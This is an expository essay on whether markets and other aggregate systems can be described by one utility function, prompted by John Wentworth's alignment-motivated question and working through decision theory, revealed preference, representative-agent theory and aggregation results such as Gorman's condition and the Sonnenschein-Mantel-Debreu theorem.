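# Whether markets and other complex systems can be described by a single utility function

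## What it means to say that a system has a utility function

A utility function assigns each outcome a number such that a person or other system always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers and investors, and decision theorists use them to define what makes someone's choices consistent. Both sometimes extend the idea to groups of decision makers, such as a household, a nation's consumers or a stock market. Journalists do the same, more loosely, when they write about what "the market" wants or expects. It is far from obvious that traders with different tastes and opinions collectively have wants or expectations in the theory's exact sense.

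In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan interviews a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Wentworth had been looking at bacteria and financial markets for clues about what agents are. According to the efficient market hypothesis, outsiders cannot expect to extract money from a large financial market. According to a family of results called coherence theorems, a system that trades, and that nobody can pump money out of, maximises expected utility (roughly, the average utility of its options, weighted by probability). Together, these claims imply that a market has both a utility function and a set of probabilities on which it acts. Wentworth therefore asked, "what's the utility function and the Bayesian model for a financial market?"

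The "Bayesian model" in that question is the set of probabilities a system acts on. Later sections call it a world-model, and economists call it beliefs. Wentworth concluded that a market need not have a utility function, because the terms on which it trades depend on how wealth is spread among its traders. Other people dispute what follows from that, and some dispute the coherence theorems too. Judging these claims requires fairly exact definitions.

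### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Decision theorists usually start from preferences and get to numbers afterwards. A preference relation records, for pairs of options A and B, whether the system ranks B at least as high as A. If the ranking holds in both directions, the system is indifferent between the two; if it holds in one direction only, the preference is strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) puts two basic conditions on such a relation:

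- **Completeness:** for any two options, the system ranks at least one of them at least as high as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if B ranks at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then C ranks at least as high as A.

When the set of options is finite, a utility function exists if and only if both of these conditions hold. One can then rank the options from worst to best, allowing ties, and number them in that order. The numbers carry no information beyond the order, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300.

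The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, they swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. They now have A again but less money, and a trading partner can repeat the cycle.

A system's preferences are incomplete if they leave some pairs of options unranked, which is different from ranking them as equal. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, distinguishes the two by behaviour. An indifferent system will swap back and forth between the options as long as swapping is free, while a system with no preference keeps whatever it already has. A later post that he co-wrote, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), gives a short proof that unranked options can't simply be assigned equal utility. Suppose a system prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but ranks anchovy against neither. If unranked options had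 equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, which contradicts the system's preference for pepperoni.

### Adding risk, and then beliefs

Numbers that only rank options can't be used to compare gambles, because the comparison also depends on the sizes of the gaps between the numbers. Suppose one fair coin toss gives an option numbered 2 or 4, and another gives an option numbered 0 or 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabelling the top option from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now ranks higher.

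Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the gaps with lotteries. The Encyclopedia's example is a person who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If this person finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of any lottery is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its chance:

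EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem takes probabilities as given. It assumes a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries over them that includes every mixture of its members. The first two axioms require the system's ranking of these lotteries to be complete and transitive. The third, continuity, requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is as good as B. The fourth, independence, requires that if B ranks at least as high as A, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery. A system's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value the system always maximises.

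That function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, like a temperature scale. This is a serious limitation when studying groups. Two people can rank every lottery identically even if one is delighted by the best option and the other finds it merely the least bad. Their preferences don't determine how to convert one person's utility into the other's. One can't simply add up the traders' utility functions and call the total the market's, because the total depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

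In 1954, Leonard Savage removed the assumption that probabilities are given. He started from states of the world (rain or no rain), outcomes (a miserable wet stroll or a comfortable one) and preferences over acts. An act, such as going out without an umbrella, assigns an outcome to each state. From preferences that satisfy his axioms, Savage derived a unique probability function over the states and a utility function over the outcomes, such that the system always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

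A person's preferences between bets can reveal which events they think are more likely. Suppose someone can choose between winning a prize if a coin lands heads and winning the same prize if it lands tails. If they strictly prefer the bet on heads, and care how the coin lands only because of the prize, they must think heads is more likely.

Savage's theorem best fits Wentworth's question because it derives beliefs as well as a utility function. But it requires a ranking of every assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The ranking of outcomes must also stay the same in every state. An individual can perhaps imagine such a ranking, but an observer can infer a market's ranking only from the trades it makes or would make.

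### What purchases reveal

Economists therefore often work from purchases instead of attitudes. A consumer with wealth w, facing prices p₁ and p₂ for two goods, can afford any bundle (x₁, x₂) with p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ ≤ w. These bundles form the budget set. Osborne and Rubinstein draw it in *Consumer behavior* as a right triangle whose sloping side, the budget line, contains the bundles that cost exactly w. Demand is the bundle the consumer picks, as a function of prices and wealth.

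Paul Samuelson found a condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, that demand must satisfy if it comes from a single utility maximiser. As *WARP and the Slutsky matrix* (Border, 2016) states it, a consumer who buys bundle x when y is in the budget set prefers x to y, and so should never buy y when x is in the budget set.

Suppose a shopper has 10 coins each week and buys only apples and loaves:

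| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What the shopper buys | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves (10 coins) | 8 coins |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves (10 coins) | 8 coins |

In the first week the shopper could have afforded the second week's bundle with 2 coins to spare, but turned it down. In the second week the reverse happened. If more food is always better, the first choice implies that the loaf-heavy bundle has strictly higher utility and the second implies that it has strictly lower utility, so no single utility function fits both weeks. With three or more goods, a buyer's choices can pass every pairwise comparison of this kind and still form a longer cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. A full revealed preference test checks whether observed choices at various prices could all have come from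 one utility function, so it looks for these longer cycles too.

The test does not depend on what is inside the buyer, so one can run it on a person, a household, or the total purchases of a country. But if preference just means choice, completeness is guaranteed, because the buyer has to choose something. A system that always keeps what it has, for example, will seem to rank every bundle until someone starts it with a different one.

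### Equilibrium, and two meanings of "efficient"

When many such buyers trade with one another, a competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and an allocation of goods at which total demand matches total supply and each trader, taking the prices as given, gets the bundle they most want among those they can afford. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no reallocation would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. In *Why Financial Markets Are Inefficient*, Farmer (2013) describes the first welfare theorem as giving the conditions under which free trade in competitive markets leads to a Pareto efficient outcome. Versions of the theorem that include risk assume complete markets, in which people can make trades contingent on any future event they will be able to observe. Farmer thinks the theorem's conditions do not hold in the real world.

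Even where they do hold, Pareto efficiency is much weaker than maximising something. If two people both want bread and there are ten loaves, an even split is efficient, and so is giving all ten to either person. Efficiency rules out waste but doesn't determine who gets what. A utility function for the pair would also have to rank the efficient allocations against one another, which Pareto efficiency does not do.

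The efficient market hypothesis uses "efficient" in another sense, to describe a market whose prices nobody can beat. A system that maximised expected utility with excellent information might well produce such prices, but so might thousands of traders who pursue unrelated goals and exploit every mispricing until none is left. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023), one of the two speakers insists that good enough optimisers have beliefs you can't beat, but that not everything you can't beat is an optimiser.

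The dialogue also distinguishes being inexploitable from maximising utility, which are easy to confuse. A system is inexploitable if nobody can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it with less of what it values and nothing in return. Even a locked safe meets this condition, because it accepts no trades. But the safe also can't accept free money, which a utility maximiser that values money would take.

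In Soares's example, a system can trade one of its mushrooms for a pepper, and one of its peppers for two mushrooms. Accepting both trades would leave it with one extra mushroom. If it refuses both, it loses nothing it had, but it has one mushroom fewer than it could have had. Here, a "forgone certain gain" means a set of trades that a system refuses even though accepting all of them would surely leave it better off.

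Both speakers agree that to have a utility function, a system must be inexploitable and must also do something like refuse to pass up certain gains. They disagree about whether markets meet this second condition. Even a system that met both might not satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that no one has given an argument that violating continuity, one of those axioms, leads to a guaranteed loss. So the step in Wentworth's puzzle from "nobody can pump money out of it" to "it maximises expected utility" has at least one gap, and probably two.

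### Existence, recovery and agency

Wentworth's question bundles together three others, and a yes to one of them does not settle the rest.

The lecture notes *Revealed Preferences and Utility Functions* (2018) call choices rationalizable when some complete and transitive ranking would have produced them. Whether a market has a utility function may depend on what counts as an outcome. A market might have no utility function over the total amounts of each good that its traders hold, but still have one over complete lists of who holds what.

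Even if a system has a utility function, an observer may be unable to recover it from behaviour. This can happen even with a single investor. Polemarchakis and Selden (1981) treat existence, uniqueness and recoverability as separate problems, and point out that very different representations of an investor's preferences will generally produce indistinguishable demand for assets, even to an observer who knows the whole demand function, the probabilities of the states and what every asset pays. Beliefs are no easier to isolate. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) interprets the probabilities inferred from bets and prices as products of probabilities and marginal utilities (the value of one more coin). If people pay a lot for a coin that arrives only in a recession, an observer cannot tell from the price alone whether they think a recession is likely or expect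 to be poor in one and need the coin more.

A final question is whether having a utility function is what makes something an agent. Bales distinguishes a system that computes with explicit probabilities and utilities from one that merely acts as if it did, and he holds that the difference doesn't matter for prediction. It might matter a great deal for understanding what a system is. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that the probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem need not match anyone's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) go further and argue that representation theorems cannot serve as the foundation of decision theory. The Encyclopedia replies that inference to the best explanation still favours interpreting the probabilities and utilities as real beliefs and desires. That is reasonable for people, because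 there are plenty of other grounds for thinking that they have beliefs and desires, but those grounds are missing for a market.

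## What economists mean by a representative agent

Economists often model a whole economy as a representative agent, an imagined person who, given the group's total resources, would make the same choices as the group. If every market had one, the agent's utility function would be the market's, and Wentworth's question would be easy to answer. But economists use the term for at least four things. The least demanding kind exists in almost any textbook market but tells us little about it, and the most demanding kind hardly ever exists.

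### From Marshall's firm to the single household

The idea goes back to the nineteenth century. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman 1992) quotes Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 called a single dealer a "representative particular" who stands for a class of competitors. Edgeworth described two such dealers trading with each other. Around 1890, Alfred Marshall introduced a "representative firm". According to *Retrospectives* (Hartley 1996), Marshall only wanted to describe the supply curve of an industry whose firms differ. Economists dropped the device after critics objected that it ignored important differences and couldn't account for growth.

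The representative agent came back in the 1970s. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that past statistical relations between totals, such as inflation and unemployment, are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists responded by deriving the totals from individual decisions. Jackson and Yariv recount in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (2018) that using a representative agent became standard practice after this "Lucas critique". Economists have since used it to study saving, business cycles and the design of taxes.

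Kirman thinks modellers had a more specific motive than simplicity. To compare an economy before and after a policy change, they want it to have one equilibrium and to return there after a disturbance. An economy of many consumers may have several equilibria, some of them unstable. An economy with one textbook consumer has neither problem. But it also has no trade, because there is only one consumer, and Kirman notes that a stock market would have no meaningful role in it.

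The four things that economists call a representative agent differ in what the imagined person has to match:

- An equilibrium representative would choose the group's total consumption at the prices and total resources of one particular equilibrium.
- A demand representative would buy exactly what the group buys in total, at all prices and all levels of total income.
- A welfare representative is a demand representative who also prefers one situation to another whenever every member of the group does.
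- A same-family representative has a utility function of the same form as the members' and differs from them only in some parameter, such as aversion to risk.

### Matching one equilibrium

Suppose Ana and Ben each own 4 apples and 4 loaves of bread. Ana always spends three quarters of her budget on apples and the rest on bread, and Ben does the reverse. If an apple and a loaf each cost one coin, Ana and Ben each have a budget of 8 coins. Ana wants 6 apples and 2 loaves, and Ben wants 2 apples and 6 loaves, so together they want the 8 apples and 8 loaves that exist. An imagined person with 16 coins who spends half on each good would also buy 8 of each. That person is therefore an equilibrium representative for the pair.

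Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed how to find a representative agent in general. He gives each consumer i a Pareto weight αᵢ and finds the feasible allocation that maximises the weighted sum of utilities. Each good's price is the amount by which that sum would rise with one more unit of the good. At these prices supply matches demand and firms maximise profit, but some people's bundles may cost more than their income and other people's less. Negishi therefore raises the weights of people with income left over and lowers the weights of those who overspend. By a fixed-point theorem, every budget balances at some set of weights, and the allocation is then a competitive equilibrium. At that equilibrium, each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income.

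The representative's utility from a total bundle X is the best weighted sum that the group could get by sharing X out:

U(X) = max Σ αᵢuᵢ(xᵢ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … = X

Ana's spending fits the utility function ¾ ln a + ¼ ln b, where a and b are her apples and loaves, and Ben's fits ¼ ln a + ¾ ln b. Economists call such functions Cobb-Douglas. With equal incomes, they get equal weights, and the formula gives ½ ln A + ½ ln B plus a constant for totals of A apples and B loaves. This is the utility function of someone who spends half their income on each good.

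The conditions are mild by the standards of economic theory. Negishi assumes that utility functions are continuous, increasing and concave (so extra consumption never becomes more valuable to someone as they consume more) and that production has no increasing returns. The equilibrium must also be efficient, which the first welfare theorem guarantees when markets are complete. The method extends to asset markets because a coin that arrives only in a recession counts as a separate good. Leisen (2020) credits Rubinstein and Constantinides with the result that a representative agent can support equilibrium asset prices. The title of Constantinides (1982), *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation*, indicates that the result doesn't need a demand representative.

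Such a representative is of little use for prediction, though. Suppose Ben gives Ana 2 apples and 2 loaves:

| | Before the gift | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Total goods | 8 apples, 8 loaves | 8 apples, 8 loaves |
| Ana's share of income, and her Pareto weight | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| The representative's utility function | ½ ln A + ½ ln B | ⅝ ln A + ⅜ ln B |
| Price of an apple | 1 loaf | 1⅔ loaves |

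The old representative would still value the same 8 apples and 8 loaves one for one. An economist can build a new representative whose valuation fits the new price, but only by first solving for the new equilibrium, which the representative was supposed to help find. A tax, a subsidy or a good harvest that benefits some people more than others can shift the weights in the same way. Kirman calls the method a "trick" for this reason. Leisen adds that, in finance, a representative who supports prices over one period may need a utility function of a different form over a longer one.

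### Matching demand at every price

If both goods still cost one coin after the gift, Ana and Ben would together want 10 apples and 6 loaves. Before the gift, they wanted 8 of each, with the same prices and the same 16 coins between them. Total demand therefore depends on who holds the coins, so no single consumer whose choices depend only on prices and total income could reproduce it.

Economists can get around this in two ways. They can assume that everyone would spend an extra coin in the same way, but *New Developments in Aggregation Economics* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2011) points out that this conflicts with household spending data. Or they can restrict how income is divided. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) assumes a rule that determines each person's income from prices and total income. A demand representative is then any utility function that generates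 the group's total demand under that rule. If Ana and Ben each always receive half the total income, the utility function of the person who spends half on each good qualifies.

Under this definition, the representative must buy what the members buy in total, but its preferences can differ from theirs.

### Jerison's reversal

In 1984, Jerison produced the first numerical example of a representative agent whose preferences conflict with those of everyone it represents. As Kirman describes it, two people have preferences similar to Cobb-Douglas and receive fixed shares of total income. The representative's purchases exactly equal the two people's combined purchases. Yet for two combinations of prices and total income, a and b, the representative prefers what it buys in a, while both people prefer what they buy in b.

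In a later example in Jerison's 1997 paper, two people split income equally, and the price of one good doubles. Each of them needs 75% more income to be as well off as before, but their representative needs only about 12% more. So if total income rises by 40% along with the price, the representative prefers the new situation even though both people prefer the old one.

Jerison also proves that the reversal cannot happen if the total bundle from b would cost less than the group's total income in a, because at least one person could then have bought their own b bundle in a with money to spare, and so prefers a. A reversal therefore needs two situations that can't be ranked directly from the group's purchases, so the representative's ranking comes from many small steps through intermediate prices. When a price rises slightly, the representative needs compensation equal to the price rise times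 the group's purchases. If the members split that sum equally, those who buy more than the average get too little and those who buy less get too much. These gains and losses affect what they buy next, and over a large price rise the effects can build up until every member is undercompensated even though the representative is fully compensated.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The 75% example requires unusual tastes, because both people buy less of one of the goods as they get richer. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income is enough to make the representative agree with the people. Jerison also examined a well-known calculation by Lucas, whose representative consumer would give up 42% of its initial consumption to raise consumption growth from 3% to 6% a year. With preferences commonly used in macroeconomics, the largest discrepancy he found in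 the income needed as compensation was just under 3.4%. He thinks it would be going too far to abandon representative consumers because of such reversals.

A representative agent is a welfare representative if it never contradicts a preference that everyone in the group shares. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) reports a theorem by Dow and Werlang that an agent is a welfare representative exactly when its preferences match some social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one score. But that rule might weigh people in a way that a government or the people themselves would reject. The paper also shows that a group can have a demand representative even if its division of income isn't optimal under any social welfare function.

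### Resembling the members

Modellers usually go further and give the representative the same kind of utility function that they would give a person. Jackson and Yariv examine this practice. They write a member's utility as V(x, a), where x is consumption and a is a parameter such as risk aversion or patience. If the members all consume the same x, as a family shares a house, a same-family representative exists when some weights λᵢ and some parameter ā satisfy

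V(x, ā) = Σ λᵢV(x, aᵢ) for every x

They illustrate the difficulty with members who have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that each dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption equally at every level of consumption. Suppose a household has two such members, with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, and chooses by the equally weighted sum of their utilities. That sum describes the household's choices and respects unanimity, so it is a welfare representative. But the sum's coefficient is 0.5 when consumption is 1 and only about 0.24 when consumption is 100, because the less risk-averse member dominates as consumption grows. So the household doesn't have constant relative risk aversion, even though both of its members do.

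When members consume separately, Jackson and Yariv require V(Σλᵢxᵢ, ā) = Σλᵢ V(xᵢ, aᵢ) for every allocation. Almost none of the utility functions that economists use meet this condition. It is very strict because it must hold even for wasteful allocations that no market would produce. Ana and Ben, who are both Cobb-Douglas consumers, have a Cobb-Douglas representative when their incomes are equal. They still fail the condition, because the representative's utility equals the weighted sum of theirs only when they share the goods efficiently. The result is therefore a bigger problem for an economist who wants a formula for average utility than for one who only wants to predict purchases.

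### Kirman's criticisms and the modellers' replies

Kirman writes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". The most basic of his four objections is that nothing in the theory justifies treating a group of utility maximisers as a single utility maximiser. The group's total purchases can violate even the weak axiom of revealed preference.

The economist John Quiggin defended the modellers on this point in a 2009 blog post, *A snippet on representative agents*. He argued that trade evens out differences in taste. If an orange costs twice as much as an apple, everyone who trades will, at the margin, give two apples for an orange, whichever fruit they like more. This is right about people who buy both, but it gives only an equilibrium representative. Ana and Ben agree on the value of an apple both before and after the gift, but no one could predict from their agreement that the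 value will rise from 1 loaf to 1⅔.

Kirman sees more hope in the opposite direction, citing work by Grandmont in which sufficiently diverse tastes make total demand well behaved, even if the only rational thing individuals do is stay within their budgets. In the limiting case, the economy's demand matches that of a single Cobb-Douglas consumer, who doesn't meaningfully represent anyone. A market could therefore behave as though it maximised a utility function even if none of its members maximised anything.

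His second complaint is that a representative who fits the economy before a policy change may not fit it afterwards. One of his examples is Kupiec and Sharpe's study of margin requirements, the rules on how much of their own money investors must put up when they buy shares on credit. New requirements bind only some traders, so predictions based on the original representative get their effect on share prices wrong. In reply, Quiggin doubted that including differences between people, in a form simple enough to model, would radically change the predictions of standard macroeconomic models, and he challenged readers to name a model in which it did.

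Some early models with many different households supported the use of a representative agent. According to the Economics Observatory's *How are economic models adapting to rising inequality and the pandemic*, households in the models of the 1980s and 1990s differed in income and faced uncertainty about it, yet most reacted quite similarly to an economy-wide shock. Newer models, called HANK ("heterogeneous agent New Keynesian") models, combine more realistic household finances with prices that adjust slowly. *Microeconomic Heterogeneity and Macroeconomic Shocks* (Kaplan and Violante, 2018) compares one such model, fitted to the US economy, with its representative-agent counterpart and finds that how closely the two agree depends on the shock. Pascal's review of this literature, *Heterogeneity in Macroeconomic Models*, concludes that differences between households can significantly alter how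 monetary policy affects the economy. Kaplan (2017) wrote that most macroeconomists think the distribution of consumption and wealth matters for the behaviour of economy-wide totals.

Quiggin had already conceded part of the point in the discussion under his post. Differences in taste between apples and oranges still seemed unimportant to him, but he thought differences in fortune were more likely to matter when people can't insure against bad luck. Economic theory gives a reason to expect this. Without such insurance, markets are incomplete, and the equilibrium may not be efficient enough for Negishi's construction to work.

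Kirman's third complaint is Jerison's reversal. Kirman says it is easy to find papers that treat a gain for the representative agent as a gain for society. Jerison's small figures partly address this, but they bound the error only when everyone disagrees with the representative. Most policies help some people and hurt others, and whether the representative favors such a policy depends on how its preferences happen to weight the two groups.

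Finally, Kirman argues that representative agents make theories hard to test. If a model with one consumer fails, economists can't tell whether the theory of behaviour or the assumption of a single consumer is wrong. US consumption, for example, is smoother than a common theory of saving predicts for one consumer whose income follows the national total. Diebold and Rudebusch defended the single consumer by assuming that it considers possible income changes in the very long run. Clarida got similarly smooth totals from ordinary savers who differ only in age. In finance, Constantinides and Duffie's *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers* (1996) showed that lasting, uninsurable shocks to people's incomes can resolve the failures of representative-consumer models. They chose the pattern of shocks to achieve this, so their result doesn't show whether real households face such a pattern.

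### Whether the term covers Wentworth's question

Thomas Kwa, who had searched the economics literature with Ryan Kidd, argued in an online discussion that this work doesn't address the general question of whether a market has any complete preference ordering. He was 90% sure that economists use "representative agent" to mean that a market's preferences resemble those of a typical member. Kwa and Kidd had found one paper that ruled out a market utility function of a certain restricted form, but nothing that ruled one out in general.

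Kwa's reading fits the same-family representative, and the paper seems to be Jackson and Yariv's. The reading doesn't fit the demand representative, which is any utility function that generates the group's total demand, even if it barely resembles the members' own utility functions. If total purchases violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, no complete and transitive ranking of total quantities on which more is better can explain them. This answers Kwa's question in general, at least for rankings of total quantities.

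But a market's utility function might instead rank allocations, which are complete lists of who holds what. Kwa has a point here, because a demand representative's utility depends only on totals. Negishi's weighted sum ranks all allocations, but its weights come from the equilibrium it describes, so Ben's gift to Ana changes the ranking. The lack of a demand representative therefore counts against a market utility function over total quantities, but doesn't settle whether the market has a stable one over allocations.

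## When many consumers behave like one

Two people can each choose consistently even though no utility function fits their combined purchases. Suppose Cara and Dan each have 4 coins a week to spend on rice and fish:

| | Price of rice | Price of fish | Cara buys | Dan buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 rice, 0 fish | 1.2 rice, 1.6 fish | 3.2 rice, 1.6 fish |
| Week 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 rice, 1.25 fish | 0 rice, 2 fish | 1.5 rice, 3.25 fish |

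Cara's choices are consistent. In week 2 she could have bought her week 1 bundle for only 2 coins, so she must prefer her week 2 bundle. In week 1 that bundle would have cost 4.25 coins, more than she had. Dan's choices are consistent too. He could have afforded his week 2 bundle in week 1, but in week 2 his week 1 bundle would have cost 4.4 coins, more than he had.

Together they have 8 coins each week. Their week 2 total would have cost 6.25 coins in week 1, and their week 1 total would have cost 6.4 coins in week 2, so they could afford both totals in either week. A single consumer who always wants more food would not choose the week 1 total in week 1 and the week 2 total in week 2 under these conditions, so the pair violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

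The change in prices makes Cara richer and Dan poorer at the same time, which cannot happen to one person. Cara lives on rice, so when it becomes cheap she has coins left over, which she spends on fish. When fish becomes expensive, Dan gives up rice to keep buying it. Together they end up with less rice and more fish, even though rice is now cheaper and fish is more expensive. The problem would disappear if Cara spent each coin she gained on exactly what Dan gave up for each coin he lost, because their gains and losses would offset each other.

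### Gorman's condition

An Engel curve plots how much of a good someone buys at each level of income while prices stay fixed. In 1953 William Gorman worked out when a group's total demand depends only on its total income, however the members divide that income. Everyone's Engel curves for a given good must be straight lines with the same slope. Chiappori and Ekeland trace the idea back to Antonelli in 1886. In symbols, a person i with income yᵢ facing prices p must buy

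xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p)yᵢ

The term aᵢ can differ from person to person, but b must be the same for everyone. Adding up everyone's purchases then gives Σaᵢ(p) + b(p)(y₁ + y₂ + …), which depends on incomes only through their total. If one person gives another a coin, the giver's purchases fall by b(p) and the receiver's rise by the same amount, so total demand doesn't change. Total demand is also compatible with utility maximisation when b is shared, so the group has a demand representative.

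People can meet the condition and still differ. Suppose each person first buys their own list of necessities, then spends 60% of what is left on rice and 40% on fish. Their Engel curves are parallel as long as everyone can afford the necessities. But rich and poor must still spend any extra money in the same way, and as noted earlier, real households do not.

Economists have also found a less demanding version, in which total demand depends on incomes through some summary of their distribution. In one widely used case, the share of income that a person spends on each good changes in a straight line with the logarithm of income, and everyone has the same preferences. The group then divides its budget as a single member would with income ỹ, where

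ln ỹ = (Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ) / (Σ yᵢ)

If two people have 4 coins each, ỹ is 4. If one has 7 coins and the other has 1, ỹ is about 5.5, although the total is still 8. The group behaves like one consumer here only if that consumer's income rises when the group becomes more unequal.

### Fixing or managing the division of income

Tastes can differ more if incomes are less free to vary. Kirman cites a 1961 result by Eisenberg, which requires everyone to receive a fixed share of total income and to have homothetic tastes. A person's tastes are homothetic if, at any given prices, doubling their income doubles their purchases of every good. The group's utility from a total bundle X is then

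U(X) = max Σ sᵢ ln uᵢ(xᵢ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … = X

Here sᵢ is person i's share of income, and uᵢ is their utility function, scaled so that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. Because of the logarithm, prices at the maximum are proportional to sᵢ times person i's marginal utilities, divided by uᵢ. With this scaling, each good's marginal utility times its quantity, summed over all goods, equals uᵢ. Person i's bundle therefore costs the fraction sᵢ of the total, so everyone can afford their part of the best division.

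Ana and Ben, the shoppers in the earlier example, meet Eisenberg's conditions as long as each always receives half the income. Cara and Dan also have fixed, equal incomes, but their tastes are not homothetic. With homothetic tastes, neither would have switched from rice to fish when rice became cheaper and fish more expensive.

In 1956 Paul Samuelson suggested a different solution, in which a family redistributes income among its members whenever prices change, to maximise some index W(u₁, u₂, …) that rises with each member's utility. The family's total purchases then match those of one consumer whose utility from any bundle is the highest W the family could reach by dividing that bundle among its members. At the week 2 prices, such a family might move coins from Cara to Dan.

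Chiappori and Ekeland point out that the required division of income usually depends on prices in a complicated way. A family could perhaps keep adjusting the division as prices change, but nobody does this for a stock market. Samuelson's family would also behave the same way whichever member received a given payment, which conflicts with evidence from real households. Even if a family did behave this way, an observer could not work out its members' utility functions from its total purchases, because many families whose members have different utility functions would buy the same things.

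### How little survives without such conditions

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein asked what one can know about a group's total demand if its members are ordinary utility maximisers and nothing restricts how their tastes and incomes are related. The usual setting is an economy in which people start with goods and trade them. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they own. Kirman lists three properties that carry over from individuals to the group:

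- **Continuity:** a small change in prices causes only a small change in excess demand.
- **Walras' law:** the total value of excess demand is zero at any prices, because everyone pays for what they buy by selling things of equal value.
- **Homogeneity of degree zero:** only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem shows that total excess demand need not inherit any other property of individual demand. Gérard Debreu proved in 1974 that for any function with these three properties, and any minimum price above zero, there is a group of consumers with textbook preferences whose total excess demand equals that function whenever all prices exceed the minimum. The group needs no more members than there are goods.

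A short proof by Chiappori and Ekeland makes the result easier to understand. If z(p) is a possible excess demand for one consumer, then so is k(p)z(p), where k is any positive function of relative prices. The theory of the individual therefore barely restricts how strongly someone responds at each price, as long as the direction of their trades stays the same. With enough consumers who want to trade in enough different directions, positive combinations of their trades can reach every point that Walras' law allows. We can then produce any of these totals by adjusting each consumer's k.

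Rolf Mantel showed in 1976 that the theorem still holds if every consumer has homothetic tastes. This doesn't contradict Eisenberg's result, which depends on each consumer having a fixed share of total income. People in Mantel's economy earn their income by selling what they own, so a change in prices also changes their shares.

Cara and Dan have fixed incomes in coins instead of goods to sell. The corresponding theorem for that case was not proved until 1997. It covers only very smooth demand functions, and only prices near some starting point.

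The theorem shows that one can't infer a market utility function from the fact that every trader has one. It doesn't show that real markets behave strangely, because it lets an economist pick tastes and endowments that produce strange market behaviour, and real people may have nothing like those tastes. The conclusion is also weaker when there are fewer consumers than goods, because total excess demand must then satisfy further conditions. A couple's behaviour is therefore more constrained than a stock market's.

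### What the replies restore

Yves Balasko objected in 1986 to the theorem's minimum price. Textbook assumptions restrict excess demand as a price approaches zero, so by excluding such prices the theorem makes the range of possible functions look much larger than it is. Kirman does not think this affects his basic point. He seems right, at least about a market utility function, since Cara and Dan's reversal happens at ordinary prices.

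Werner Hildenbrand's reply is more promising. He looked for regularity in how incomes are spread across a population, and studied a property called the law of demand. If X(p) is what someone buys at prices p and X(q) is what they buy at prices q, the law requires

(p − q)·(X(p) − X(q)) ≤ 0

One checks the law by multiplying each good's change in price by its change in quantity and adding the results. Between the two weeks, Cara's sum is 0.5 for rice plus 1.25 for fish, or 1.75, and Dan's is 1.6. Both break the law, though neither breaks the weak axiom.

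Unlike the weak axiom, the law of demand holds for a group whenever it holds for every member, because if each person's sum is zero or less, so is the group's. If the group's total income is fixed, obeying the law also rules out the kind of reversal that Cara and Dan made. A group can obey the law even when its members don't, as in Hildenbrand's 1983 example, where everyone has the same tastes and there are fewer people at each higher level of income.

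People break the law of demand when they buy less of something as they become richer. But someone with no income buys nothing, so their purchases of a good must rise with income before they can fall. If poorer people outnumber richer people, more of the population has an income at which purchases are still rising, and their behaviour outweighs that of the rest.

Real people have different tastes, and the number of people at each income usually rises with income before it falls. Hildenbrand and his colleagues therefore checked the effect of income directly in British and French surveys of family spending. The surveys did not follow the same families over time, so the researchers used slightly richer families to estimate how a family would react to a small rise in income. Chiappori and Ekeland think the results seem to support the law of demand. In related theoretical work, Jerison concluded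 that total demand satisfies the weak axiom if the purchases of people with the same income become more varied as income rises.

This restores a lot, including a single equilibrium, but it doesn't give a market a utility function, because purchases can satisfy the weak axiom and still contain the longer cycles described earlier.

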